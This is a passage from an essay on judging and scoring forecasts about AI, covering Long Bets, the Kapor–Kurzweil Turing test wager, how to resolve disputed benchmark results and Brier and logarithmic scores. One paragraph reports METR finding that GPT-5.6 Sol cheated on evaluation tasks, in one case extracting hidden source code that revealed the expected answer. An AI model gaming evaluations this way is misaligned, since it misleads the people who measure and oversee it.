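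The Long Now Foundation does follow up. Its *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) announced three judgments, on the Russian software industry, American driving and the American presidential election process. The best-known bettor, the investor Warren Buffett, won a wager worth $2,222,278, according to Avoision.

Long Bets is less useful for measuring skill. Wired reported at the launch that the founders hoped to learn what kinds of people are right most reliably. But few people add predictions each year, and many of the predictions are clearly not serious, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. All bets are also at even odds, so if both bettors expect to win, a bet shows only that one put the chance above 50 per cent and the other below. Two people who give an event a 60 and a 95 per cent chance disagree a good deal, but neither would bet against it at even odds.

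The climate scientist James Annan looked for sceptics willing to bet against global warming and approached the physicist Richard Lindzen, who had reportedly been willing to bet that temperatures would fall over the next 20 years. They never agreed on terms. Annan said Lindzen wanted odds of 50 to 1, while Lindzen said he had asked for 2 to 1, on whether the rise would exceed 0.4°C. If Annan's account is right, the failed negotiation was informative, because someone who will bet on cooling only at 50 to 1 may think it has no more than about a 2 per cent chance (1 in 51).

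In 2005 the Russian solar physicists Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev accepted Annan's offer of a bet, staking $10,000 that the average global temperature in 2012–2017 would be lower than in 1998–2003. It was higher, but they did not pay. *Long Term Bets*, a blog post by someone who has made several such wagers, recommends a simple email agreement between people who trust each other. It suggests a joint investment account when there is less trust or more money, and Long Bets, which holds the stakes, when there is very little trust.

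### The Kapor–Kurzweil wager

The first wager on Long Bets, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), is a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that none would and named the Electronic Frontier Foundation as his charity, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would and named the Kurzweil Foundation.

The two men needed a more detailed test than Turing had described, because he left out such matters as its length and the skill of the judges. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. A committee of three appoints three judges and three human participants whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and the three humans for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The computer must then pass two tests:

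- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans.

The second test is hard even for a perfect imitator. If the judges could not tell the computer from a person, it would place in the top two of four half the time, and somewhat more often with ties counting in its favour. A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. With a 50 per cent chance in each trial, it would have an 87.5 per cent chance of passing at least one out of three and a 12.5 per cent chance of passing all three. The committee can set the required number in its detailed procedures, ideally before the first session.

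The rules cover in more detail what happens if people become unavailable. Kapor and Kurzweil can each sit on the committee or name someone to take his place. If either is unavailable and has named nobody, the foundation appoints the person who best represents the views in his original essay. The third member should hold a middle position. To count as human under the rules, a judge or participant may not have machine help, even from an external computer.

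Earlier claims that a machine had passed a Turing test have not settled the bet. In 2014 the promoters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed, but Kurzweil found it lacking and published a transcript, as *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts. He did not claim victory, and he expected many more dubious announcements. A stronger claim comes from a more recent experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in which judges in five-minute conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the researchers had told each model to adopt a specific human character. The wager also allows invented life stories, but a model would have to keep one up for two hours with each judge.

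*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asks forecasters on Metaculus whether an AI will pass the wager's version of the test. A copy of the page stored on 30 October 2025 shows that they put the chance at 85 per cent. Kurzweil or anyone on the committee can call a session early by paying for it, but the foundation need not hold more than two before the final one in 2029. Because of that final session, someone will run the test even if neither man asks for it.

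### How long to wait

If the interval is too short, few predictions will have resolved, and those that have will mostly be the easy ones. If it is too long, some of the group may no longer be available. Suppose each of four panellists has a 5 per cent chance each year of dying, losing touch or losing interest. The chance that all four can attend is then about 81 per cent after one year, 36 per cent after five and 13 per cent after ten. Age also matters, as Kurzweil, for example, will be 81 at the end of 2029. Surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. *Forecasting AI Progress* could match only 49 people with their own answers from three years earlier.

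A forecast can also fail long before its review date. Before the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, many experts thought such a win was at least a decade away, as Sven Koenig recalls in Gini and colleagues. If those experts had scheduled their review for 2025, it would have come nine years after they knew the forecast was wrong. Even a five-year interval can be awkward in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the second AI100 report, almost four years before the next one was due.

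A group that cares about what happens in five years should also make some predictions that fall due after one, two and three years. One person can check these each year and send everyone the results, and the whole group can meet in the fifth year. If an event settles a prediction early, that person should record it at once. The meeting should come a few months after the last deadline, because official figures often arrive late. Annan, for example, could not have settled his bet on the last day of 2017, because the year's temperatures were not yet in.

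The organiser should be someone with no prediction on the list, and the group should name a substitute at the outset. A week before the meeting, the organiser can send round the evidence about what happened, without the original forecasts. For four people and about twenty predictions, two hours should be enough:

1. Everyone writes down the probabilities they remember giving. (10 minutes)
2. The organiser opens the record and reads out every prediction in its original wording, with its probability and a proposed result. (30 minutes)
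3. The panellists challenge any results they dispute. An outside judge, whom they chose when they made the predictions, settles what remains. (20 minutes)
4. The organiser presents the scores beside those of the baseline forecasts, and the panellists explain their hits and misses. (30 minutes)
5. Everyone writes new predictions, and the group chooses the next date and organiser. (30 minutes)

The first item repeats Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment on the panellists. They give their explanations after the results because a panellist who has already offered a good excuse for a miss will find it harder to accept that the forecast was wrong.

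## Deciding whether a prediction came true

When a group meets to review its predictions, everyone in the room already knows which ruling would help whom. The judges can limit the effect of this by following a fixed procedure:

1. Start from the written criteria. Look up the source they name and, if it settles the prediction, stop there.
2. Save a copy of the evidence, with the date and time.
3. Call the prediction true, false or unclear, and don't force an unclear case into one of the other two.
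4. Have at least two people judge each prediction separately before they compare answers. Ideally, neither has a prediction on the list.
5. Publish every verdict with its evidence, including those on which the judges disagreed.

If the wording is careful, the first step may be enough. Good Judgment Open specified in advance which leaderboard it would use to settle its question about the winning score in the 2025 ARC Prize, and how to filter it. It later resolved the question to the 20 to 30 per cent bracket.

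Judges need to save the evidence because published figures change. In September 2026, OpenAI published a page of test results when it announced its model GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2. A judge who checked while the page showed the lower figure would have recorded less than half the rate shown before and after.

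### Two verdicts on Ray Kurzweil

The predictions of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who made the Turing test wager, provide a rare chance to compare self-grading with outside grading. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains more than a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed his 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that the prediction would probably come true within a year or two, and he included these 12 when he claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions were correct. He had an interest in a high score because, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* pointed out, his ventures depended on the credibility of his vision. These ventures included a university that charged $15,000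 for nine days of executive training.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong asked other people to judge the same book. He had first checked ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then advertised for judges on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit's futurology board. Eighteen people volunteered and nine did the work.

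Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the full list in a different random order, so that anyone who stopped early would still judge a random sample. The volunteers marked each statement as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. One volunteer judged all 172, supplying almost a third of the 531 verdicts, but the totals hardly changed when Armstrong gave the nine volunteers equal weight. A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering website, judged the statements in whatever order they liked.

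In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Of the 46 people who volunteered, 34 returned their verdicts. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported much worse results for Kurzweil.

| Judges | Year predicted | True, or nearly so | Partly true or undecided | False, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
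| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Thirty-four volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The percentages do not all add up to 100 because of rounding. A quoted success rate also depends on whether undecided cases are counted. Excluding them from the nine volunteers' verdicts raises Kurzweil's success rate from 42 to 48 per cent.

The volunteers scored the 2009 predictions much lower than Kurzweil did, and a stricter deadline cannot explain the gap. Armstrong gave the predictions until 2011 to come true, whereas Kurzweil rated 78 per cent of them entirely correct by the end of 2009. Differences in how the two men divided up the text probably explain only part of the gap. Armstrong had 25 more statements than Kurzweil, but even if all 25 were extra misses, 127 successes out of 172 would still be 74 per cent.

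Most of the difference seems to come from how the judges read vague words. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be part of clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their blouses, and he cited a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct after counting the printer on a desk and noting that a single chip may contain several processors.

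Armstrong told his volunteers to read ambiguous words as a person in 1999 would have read them, and to give no benefit of the doubt. His test was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions in 2010, when he knew which devices existed and could look for some that fit his wording. Hindsight bias can easily enter a review this way, even when the written record is perfect.

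The volunteers may have made mistakes too. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that they might not have known about the newest products, while Kurzweil might have overestimated how widely people used them. This is hard to check because only about a quarter of the volunteers' verdicts came with comments, and Armstrong did not publish those. A good review would use independent judges, as Armstrong did, and publish the reasons for every verdict, as Kurzweil did.

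Independent judges also differ among themselves. The two groups of volunteers had nearly the same instructions, but the success rates they gave Kurzweil were 12 points apart. Youtopia had only about five judges, so one or two harsh ones could account for much of the gap. For that group, Armstrong also left out the instruction to judge each statement independently of the ones beside it. Kurzweil had predicted, for example, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A judge would count one miss and one hit if taking these separately, but only one miss if taking them together.

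In the 2019 exercise, the standard deviation of the judges' marks for each statement averaged 0.97 on the five-point scale. It would have been 0 if everyone had agreed, about 1.4 if the marks had been evenly spread, and 2 if half the judges had chosen "true" and half "false". The judges agreed completely on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and marked all five false. They disagreed most about whether computing was now so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", probably because that wording is vague.

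The assessors judged Kurzweil's predictions in the spring of 2020, when lockdowns had just moved much teaching online. Armstrong told them to compare the predictions with the world of 2019, because Kurzweil would otherwise have received credit for changes caused by a pandemic he had not predicted.

Reviewers who suspect a prediction is too vague can give it to half of the judges and its opposite to the other half. If most judges in each group mark their version true, the wording is too vague to test a forecaster.

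### When one event has several values

Precise wording prevents many of these disputes, but judges can still find two answers to a precise question in the same source. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, now includes results from two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. Across the six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried with each harness, Astra scored as little as 17.5 per cent with Standard but never below 96.7 per cent with Provider Adapter.

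There is a reasonable case for each. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), written before Astra's release, argues that ARC Prize's harness handicapped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, the model's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, saying that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles under those conditions.

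A reviewer can do four things with such a result. Suppose a forecaster wrote in the spring of 2026 that there was an 80 per cent chance that ARC Prize would report a score of at least 90 per cent by the end of the year. But suppose no system reaches 90 per cent with the Standard harness by then. The last column of the table gives the squared difference that would go into the Brier score.

| Choice | Verdict | Squared difference |
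|---|---|---|
| Follow the letter | True, because ARC Prize reported 99.9% | 0.04 |
| Follow the intent | False, if the forecaster had the shared harness in mind | 0.64 |
| Void the question | None | Left out of the average |
| Report both | True on one reading, false on the other | 0.04 and 0.64 |

The forecaster may well have meant the shared harness. The creator of a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, recalled ARC Prize saying that it would not test with specialised software. A trader there warned that accepting such software would turn the question into a contest over who submitted a harness built for the benchmark. That worry has some basis, since TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2 per cent to clearing every level.

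In a record of 20 forecasts, the choice between letter and intent would change this forecaster's average by 0.03 (0.60 divided by 20). The gap between competing forecasters is often smaller than that. For example, Phan and colleagues' system beat the Metaculus crowd by 0.0018 over 177 questions. If the two forecasts had differed by 16 percentage points on just one disputed question, a different ruling on it could have reversed the result.

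Reporting both verdicts is usually best when both values are sound measurements of slightly different things. The reviewer can then calculate the forecaster's whole score under each verdict and see whether the dispute matters. Often it won't matter. For example, Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* relies on the official leaderboard, and Astra's best score is above 50 per cent with either harness.

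A reviewer should not compare scores from different harnesses. News reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

METR had a worse problem in June 2026, when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts:

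| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given here |

Suppose someone had predicted a time horizon of at least 24 hours for this model. A reviewer who chose METR as the source should accept its judgement that none of the three figures is robust, and mark the prediction unclear. The prediction is false under METR's standard method, and a reviewer who applies the prediction's exact wording has a good reason to use that method, because METR adopted it before anyone knew the result. But the interval around 11.3 hours includes 24. Reporting a verdict for each figure would treat the figures as more reliable than METR does.

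### Faulty measures and measures that run out

A source can give a single clear number that is wrong. Many forecasts about AI programming have relied on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of those (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so even a perfect programmer could fall well short of full marks. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would make their scores too high.

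Because these faults push the score in opposite directions, a reviewer cannot just add 16 points. But the size of the first fault can help the reviewer decide whether to void a prediction. If someone predicted a score of 95 per cent and the best system reached 85, the faulty tests could explain the whole miss, and the reviewer should probably void the prediction. If the best system reached only 60, the faults that OpenAI found would not be enough to explain the miss, and the reviewer can call the prediction false.

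Judging the prediction by its intent gives the reviewer too much freedom unless the forecaster named a substitute measure in advance. The forecaster presumably cared about programming and not about one benchmark, but the reviewer would have to pick a replacement after seeing how AI systems had scored on all the candidates. If the benchmark's makers publish corrected scores for the same systems, the reviewer can report the original and corrected results together.

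The makers of a benchmark may also fix problems with it while forecasts are open. In April 2026 ARC Prize made its scoring on ARC-AGI-3 a little more generous. This annoyed the creator of the Manifold question about reaching 50 per cent, because people had already traded on the old rules. He would have preferred to keep those rules, but ARC Prize did not publish the results he needed to recalculate the scores, so he decided to use the updated leaderboard. Question writers can prepare for this by stating whether later scoring changes count, but keeping the old scoring works only if someone can still calculate it.

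A measure can also reach its ceiling. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the ceiling of three benchmarks: ARC-AGI-3, the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. METR's tasks have a similar limit. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

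A reviewer can still use such a result as a lower bound. Someone who predicted that Mythos Preview would reach 10 hours was right, and someone whose central estimate was 14 hours guessed too low. The result does not show whether an estimate of 20 hours was better than one of 60, so the reviewer should leave that comparison undecided.

Voiding every question whose benchmark reaches its ceiling would be unfair to the optimists, because benchmarks reach their ceilings when AI improves quickly, as the optimists expected. The reviewer would discard many of their best forecasts while still counting their misses. The same can happen when developers retire a benchmark because models have outgrown it. Voiding a question is neutral only when the reason is unrelated to whose forecasts were proving right, as when a contest loses its funding. In other cases, the reviewer should at least publish the voided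 forecasts so that readers can see whom the decision helped.

### The letter and the intent

Traders on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* disagreed about what the question meant long before a model came close. It resolves as yes if any model matches or beats the human baseline in 2026, as judged by the benchmark's makers. According to traders who had read ARC Prize's technical report, this baseline was 100 per cent, based on the second-best human performance at each level. One trader finished a game in 469 actions against a baseline of 577, but scored only 76.6 per cent, because he had been slower on a couple of levels and got no extra credit for being faster on the others. ARC Prize then changed the baseline to use the median player instead of the second-best, and another trader sold his position because the rules had changed.

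Astra's results did not remove the ambiguity, because a judge could quote ARC Prize in support of either verdict. ARC Prize announced that the model had surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, since it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels with the Provider Adapter harness. However, its best overall score was 99.9 per cent, just below 100. With the Standard harness it scored 62.7 per cent, far below 100 but above the 48 per cent that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester on a different set of puzzles.

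The main argument for judging a prediction by its exact wording is that everyone could read the wording before making their forecasts, while an account of what the writer meant is much easier to adjust afterwards. Forecasters can also allow for odd wording in their probabilities. The column *Mantic Monday* reports that traders on prediction markets now have a mocking name for someone who foresees an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality. A trader who reads the criteria can anticipate some of these losses.

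Nobody can write criteria that anticipate everything, and a forecaster who wins through an accident of wording has not shown any foresight. Kurzweil makes this argument with a scene from his own film about the future, in which an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Mitchell Kapor would then win their bet. But he thinks his own view of the future would still have been essentially correct, because Kapor, as Kurzweil understands him, thinks it will take centuries for a machine to pass the test, if one ever does.

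He has a point, but asking about several dates from the start would address it. If the reviewer instead forgives lateness afterwards, someone has to decide how late is too late, and Kurzweil would be judging his own predictions. He also switches between judging predictions by their wording and by their intent. When critics objected that hardly anyone used displays that project images onto the eye, he replied that he had never predicted they would be common, which is literally true. When a prediction missed its date, he appealed to the intent. A forecaster who can choose the more favourable standard for each prediction will rarely be wrong. Sceptics face the same temptation, and Rodney Brooks has loosened some of his own criteria and declared some results early.

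The main score should therefore follow the letter of the prediction. When the wording allows two readings, as with the human baseline, judges can look for evidence of the intent, but only in what the writer published before the outcome, such as an answer to a trader's question. If the intent is still unclear, they should mark the prediction unclear. They can publish a second score based on intent, as long as they apply it to the hits as well as the misses. On that second score, Kurzweil might gain credit for a few predictions that came true late, but he would probably lose credit for the computers in jackets.

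## Scoring the predictions

Once the judges have ruled on every prediction, each forecaster has a list of probabilities and a matching list of outcomes. A score reduces the two lists to one number, which the group can compare with other people's scores and with the score a simple rule would have received.

### Two scores that reward honesty

For a yes/no prediction, let q be the probability the forecaster gave and x the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over N predictions, the formula for the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is:

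Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (q − x)²

The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to what actually happened, which is q if the event occurred and 1 − q if it didn't. With ln as the natural logarithm, the formula is:

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is better on both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, because a forecaster who gives a 0 per cent chance to something that then happens scores infinity.

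Published scores follow several conventions. Metaculus reverses the sign so that higher is better. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, notes that tournaments usually double the squared gap, so a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. Readers need to know which convention each score uses before they compare them.

Some reasonable-looking formulas encourage people to exaggerate. Suppose forecasters simply earned the probability they gave to the right answer. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works this through for the question of whether a fair die will show a six, which has a chance of about 17 per cent. A forecaster who says 17 per cent earns 0.72 on average, and one who says 5 per cent earns 0.80. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper. A forecaster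 who believes the chance is p and states q expects these scores:

- Brier: p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p.
- Logarithmic: −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), whose slope, (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), changes from negative to positive at q = p, so the score is smallest there.

The Brier line also shows how much a mistake raises the score. The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, so nobody can avoid it. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to that term on average, and an error of 20 points adds 0.04.

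This guarantee holds only if forecasters want the best average score. If there is a prize for coming first, someone in third place with a few questions left may do better by gambling on extreme probabilities. The leader may instead switch to more cautious forecasts to protect their position, as the mathematician Niall MacKay (2025) recalls doing in his department's tournament on the 2010 football World Cup. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, he recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance and not offering a winner-takes-all prize.

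### Where the two scores disagree

The two scores differ most on rare events. Someone who says 54 per cent when the true chance is 50 adds 0.0016 to their expected Brier score, and so does someone who says 5 per cent when the true chance is 1. On the logarithmic score, the error about the rare event adds nearly eight times as much as the other (0.025 against 0.003). It is probably also the worse mistake for anyone planning for a disaster, because it overstates the risk fivefold.

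Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that the Brier score can give a better score to the forecast that is intuitively worse. For example, if an event has a 10 per cent chance, a forecaster who calls it impossible does better on average than one who says 21 per cent. Their expected penalties are 0.01 and 0.012 higher, respectively, than that of a forecaster who says 10 per cent. Metaculus chose logarithmic scores partly because it wants good forecasts of unlikely events with serious consequences.

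The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single confident miss can outweigh all of a forecaster's other predictions. Raising a forecast from 99 to 99.9 per cent improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus limits this effect by accepting only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. A group that uses the logarithmic score should set similar limits before anyone forecasts.

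On questions with more than two possible answers, the Brier score also depends on how a forecaster divided the probability among the wrong answers. MacKay gives the example of a match that Brazil wins. One person gave 50 per cent to a win, 30 to a draw and 20 to a loss, and another gave 55, 45 and 0. The first gets a slightly better Brier score despite giving Brazil less chance of winning, while the second gets a better logarithmic score. This problem does not arise with yes/no questions.

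### Five predictions in 2022

Suppose the imaginary panel of 2017 meets again in 2022 with five predictions to score. Panellist A had given probabilities further from 50 per cent than panellist B had.

| Prediction | Came true? | A said | B said | A's squared gap | B's squared gap | A's log score | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
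| 2 | No | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 4 | No | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| Average of all five | | | | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| Average of the first four | | | | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

B wins on both scores, but A was ahead on both until the fifth prediction, which accounts for more than half of A's total on each. If that event had not happened, A would have won with a Brier score of 0.14 to B's 0.18.

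One miss isn't enough to tell whether A was overconfident about the fifth event or just unlucky. The difference in logarithmic scores shows how strong the evidence is. A's total is 1.43 higher than B's, and e^1.43 is about 4.2, so the five outcomes were about four times as likely under B's probabilities as under A's. The first four outcomes were 1.4 times as likely under A's. Evidence that can change this much with one event is too weak to rank two forecasters.

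### How many questions a comparison needs

The most precise way to compare two forecasters is to give them the same questions and take the difference between their scores on each one. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for AI forecasters, explains that a surprising event worsens nearly everyone's score, so it adds a lot of noise to each forecaster's average but much less to the difference between the two averages.

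The remaining noise depends on the standard deviation of those differences, s. With n independent questions, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average difference is about 1.96 × s/√n. If s is 0.2 and one forecaster is truly better by 0.02, the margin shrinks to the size of the gap when

n = (1.96 × 0.2/0.02)² ≈ 384.

These values are realistic. MacKay shows that chance contributes no more to s than the typical gap between the two forecasters' probabilities, which is 0.22 for A and B. A true difference of 0.02 is worth knowing about because it would separate a perfect forecaster from one who is typically off by 14 percentage points. A test with 384 questions would detect it only about half the time, since chance will push the measured difference below the margin as often as above it. Detecting it four times in five would take about 785 questions.

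A panel with twenty predictions has a margin of about 0.09, which is small enough to identify a terrible forecaster but too large to rank two decent ones. When forecasters mostly agree, it takes fewer questions to establish a given gap between them. MacKay finds that if their probabilities typically differ by 0.1, a lead of more than 0.02 over 100 questions is unlikely to be luck. He won his own 64-match tournament by 0.002 and concludes that he probably got lucky. Phan and colleagues' system led the Metaculus crowd by about the same amount over 177 questions, where the margin would be 0.015 if the probabilities again typically differed by 0.1.

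Simulations give similar results, with the advantage that the researcher knows the true probabilities. In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, one forecaster always stated the true probability and others added random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24 per cent of contests with 50 questions. With 100 questions, a standard significance test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

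A large field makes the winner's score harder to interpret. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all stated nearly the same probabilities and so had nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate contestants happened to err towards the actual outcomes and scored better. Skill counted for more when Aldous made even the best contestants inaccurate. The effect may be weaker in practice, because he assumed that contestants make independent errors, and real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. In a contest between two forecasters over 100 questions, one with a typical error of 10 percentage points beat one with an error of 15 about three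 times in four.

### Why AI questions count for fewer

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, which is a poor assumption for AI. Suppose an optimist gives each of ten benchmarks a 70 per cent chance of reaching some threshold by a given date, and a sceptic gives each 30 per cent. If a new training method then raises nearly every score, nine of the ten may reach the threshold. The optimist's Brier score would be 0.13 and the sceptic's 0.45. This gap is less decisive than it looks, because the ten questions mostly measured whether progress was fast in that period. If progress had been slow, the sceptic could have won by just as much on the same questions.

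A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the score differences on every pair of questions have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 384 questions are worth 19, and no number of questions can be worth more than 20. Real questions come in clusters, so a single value of r is a simplification.

*ForecastBench* treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this may overstate how confidently it can tell systems apart, though it suggests that the variety of its subjects reduces the problem somewhat. A panel that predicts only AI has much less variety, so it should include questions about laws, prices, employment and accidents as well as benchmarks, because their outcomes have different causes. It can also average the scores within each cluster of related questions first, so that ten benchmarks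 count as one result. Similarly, Metaculus tournaments usually give less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others. Repeating the exercise over several periods also helps, because a forecaster who was right about one burst of progress then has to be right about the next few years as well.

### Baselines and easy predictions

B beat A, but both did worse than the baseline of saying 50 per cent every time, which would have scored 0.25 and 0.69. Some reviewers express this comparison as a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. The skill score is positive for anyone who beats the baseline, and here it is −0.05 for B and −0.28 for A.

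A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is usually easy to beat, because most events people ask about don't happen. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, examined 798 Metaculus questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Only 26 per cent of the events happened in time. Anyone who had answered 26 per cent to every question would have scored 0.19 without knowing anything about the subjects.

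Nobody knew that figure beforehand, so a fair baseline should use only what was available when the forecasters answered, such as the frequency in earlier sets of questions. For AI benchmarks, a stronger baseline is that the trend continues. The organiser can extend the line through past scores to the deadline and use the usual scatter around that line to turn the projection into a probability. The organiser should record this baseline along with the forecasts, because several trend lines will fit the same data and a reviewer could otherwise choose the one that gives the preferred verdict.

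The percentage of correct calls is a worse measure than either score. Someone who answered "no" to all 798 Metaculus questions would have been right 74 per cent of the time. The percentage also treats a forecast of 51 per cent and one of 99 per cent as the same call, which is why Aldous considers it extremely inefficient for comparing forecasters. In the panel's case, A was on the right side three times out of five. B was right two times out of three, not counting forecasts of 50 per cent, which are on neither side.

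Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve a Brier score in the same way. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that even a forecaster who knows every true probability can improve her score by skipping questions. Suppose her average is 0.16, which is the best score she can expect on an event with a 20 or 80 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.8). On an event with a 40 per cent chance, the best she can expect is 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6), so she should expect answering to worsen her average. To protect it, she should skip everything between 20 and 80 per cent, which includes most of the questions on which people want advice.

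The simplest remedy is for everyone to answer every question. If that isn't possible, the reviewer can compare each forecast only with others on the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the standard deviation. Metaculus' Peer score is a forecaster's average lead over everyone else who answered. These methods correct for difficulty, but they show only who did better than the others. Someone would rank first even if the whole panel were overconfident, so the comparison with a baseline is still necessary.

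### Calibration and the parts of the Brier score

Checking calibration requires many forecasts at each stated probability. If someone gives twenty events a 70 per cent chance, about fourteen should occur, but anything from ten to eighteen is consistent with perfect calibration. The panel's five predictions can't be used for this, since A never stated the same probability twice.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If half of all events in some field happen, a person who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. The Brier score can be split to separate the two qualities. Suppose group k contains n_k forecasts, all with a stated probability of q_k, and a share f_k of the events happened. If f is the share that happened overall, then

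Brier score = Σ(n_k/N)(q_k − f_k)² − Σ(n_k/N)(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f).

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

- Reliability measures calibration. Despite its name, a lower value is better, and 0 is perfect.
- Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. The formula subtracts it, so a higher value is better.
- Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, so the forecaster can't change it.

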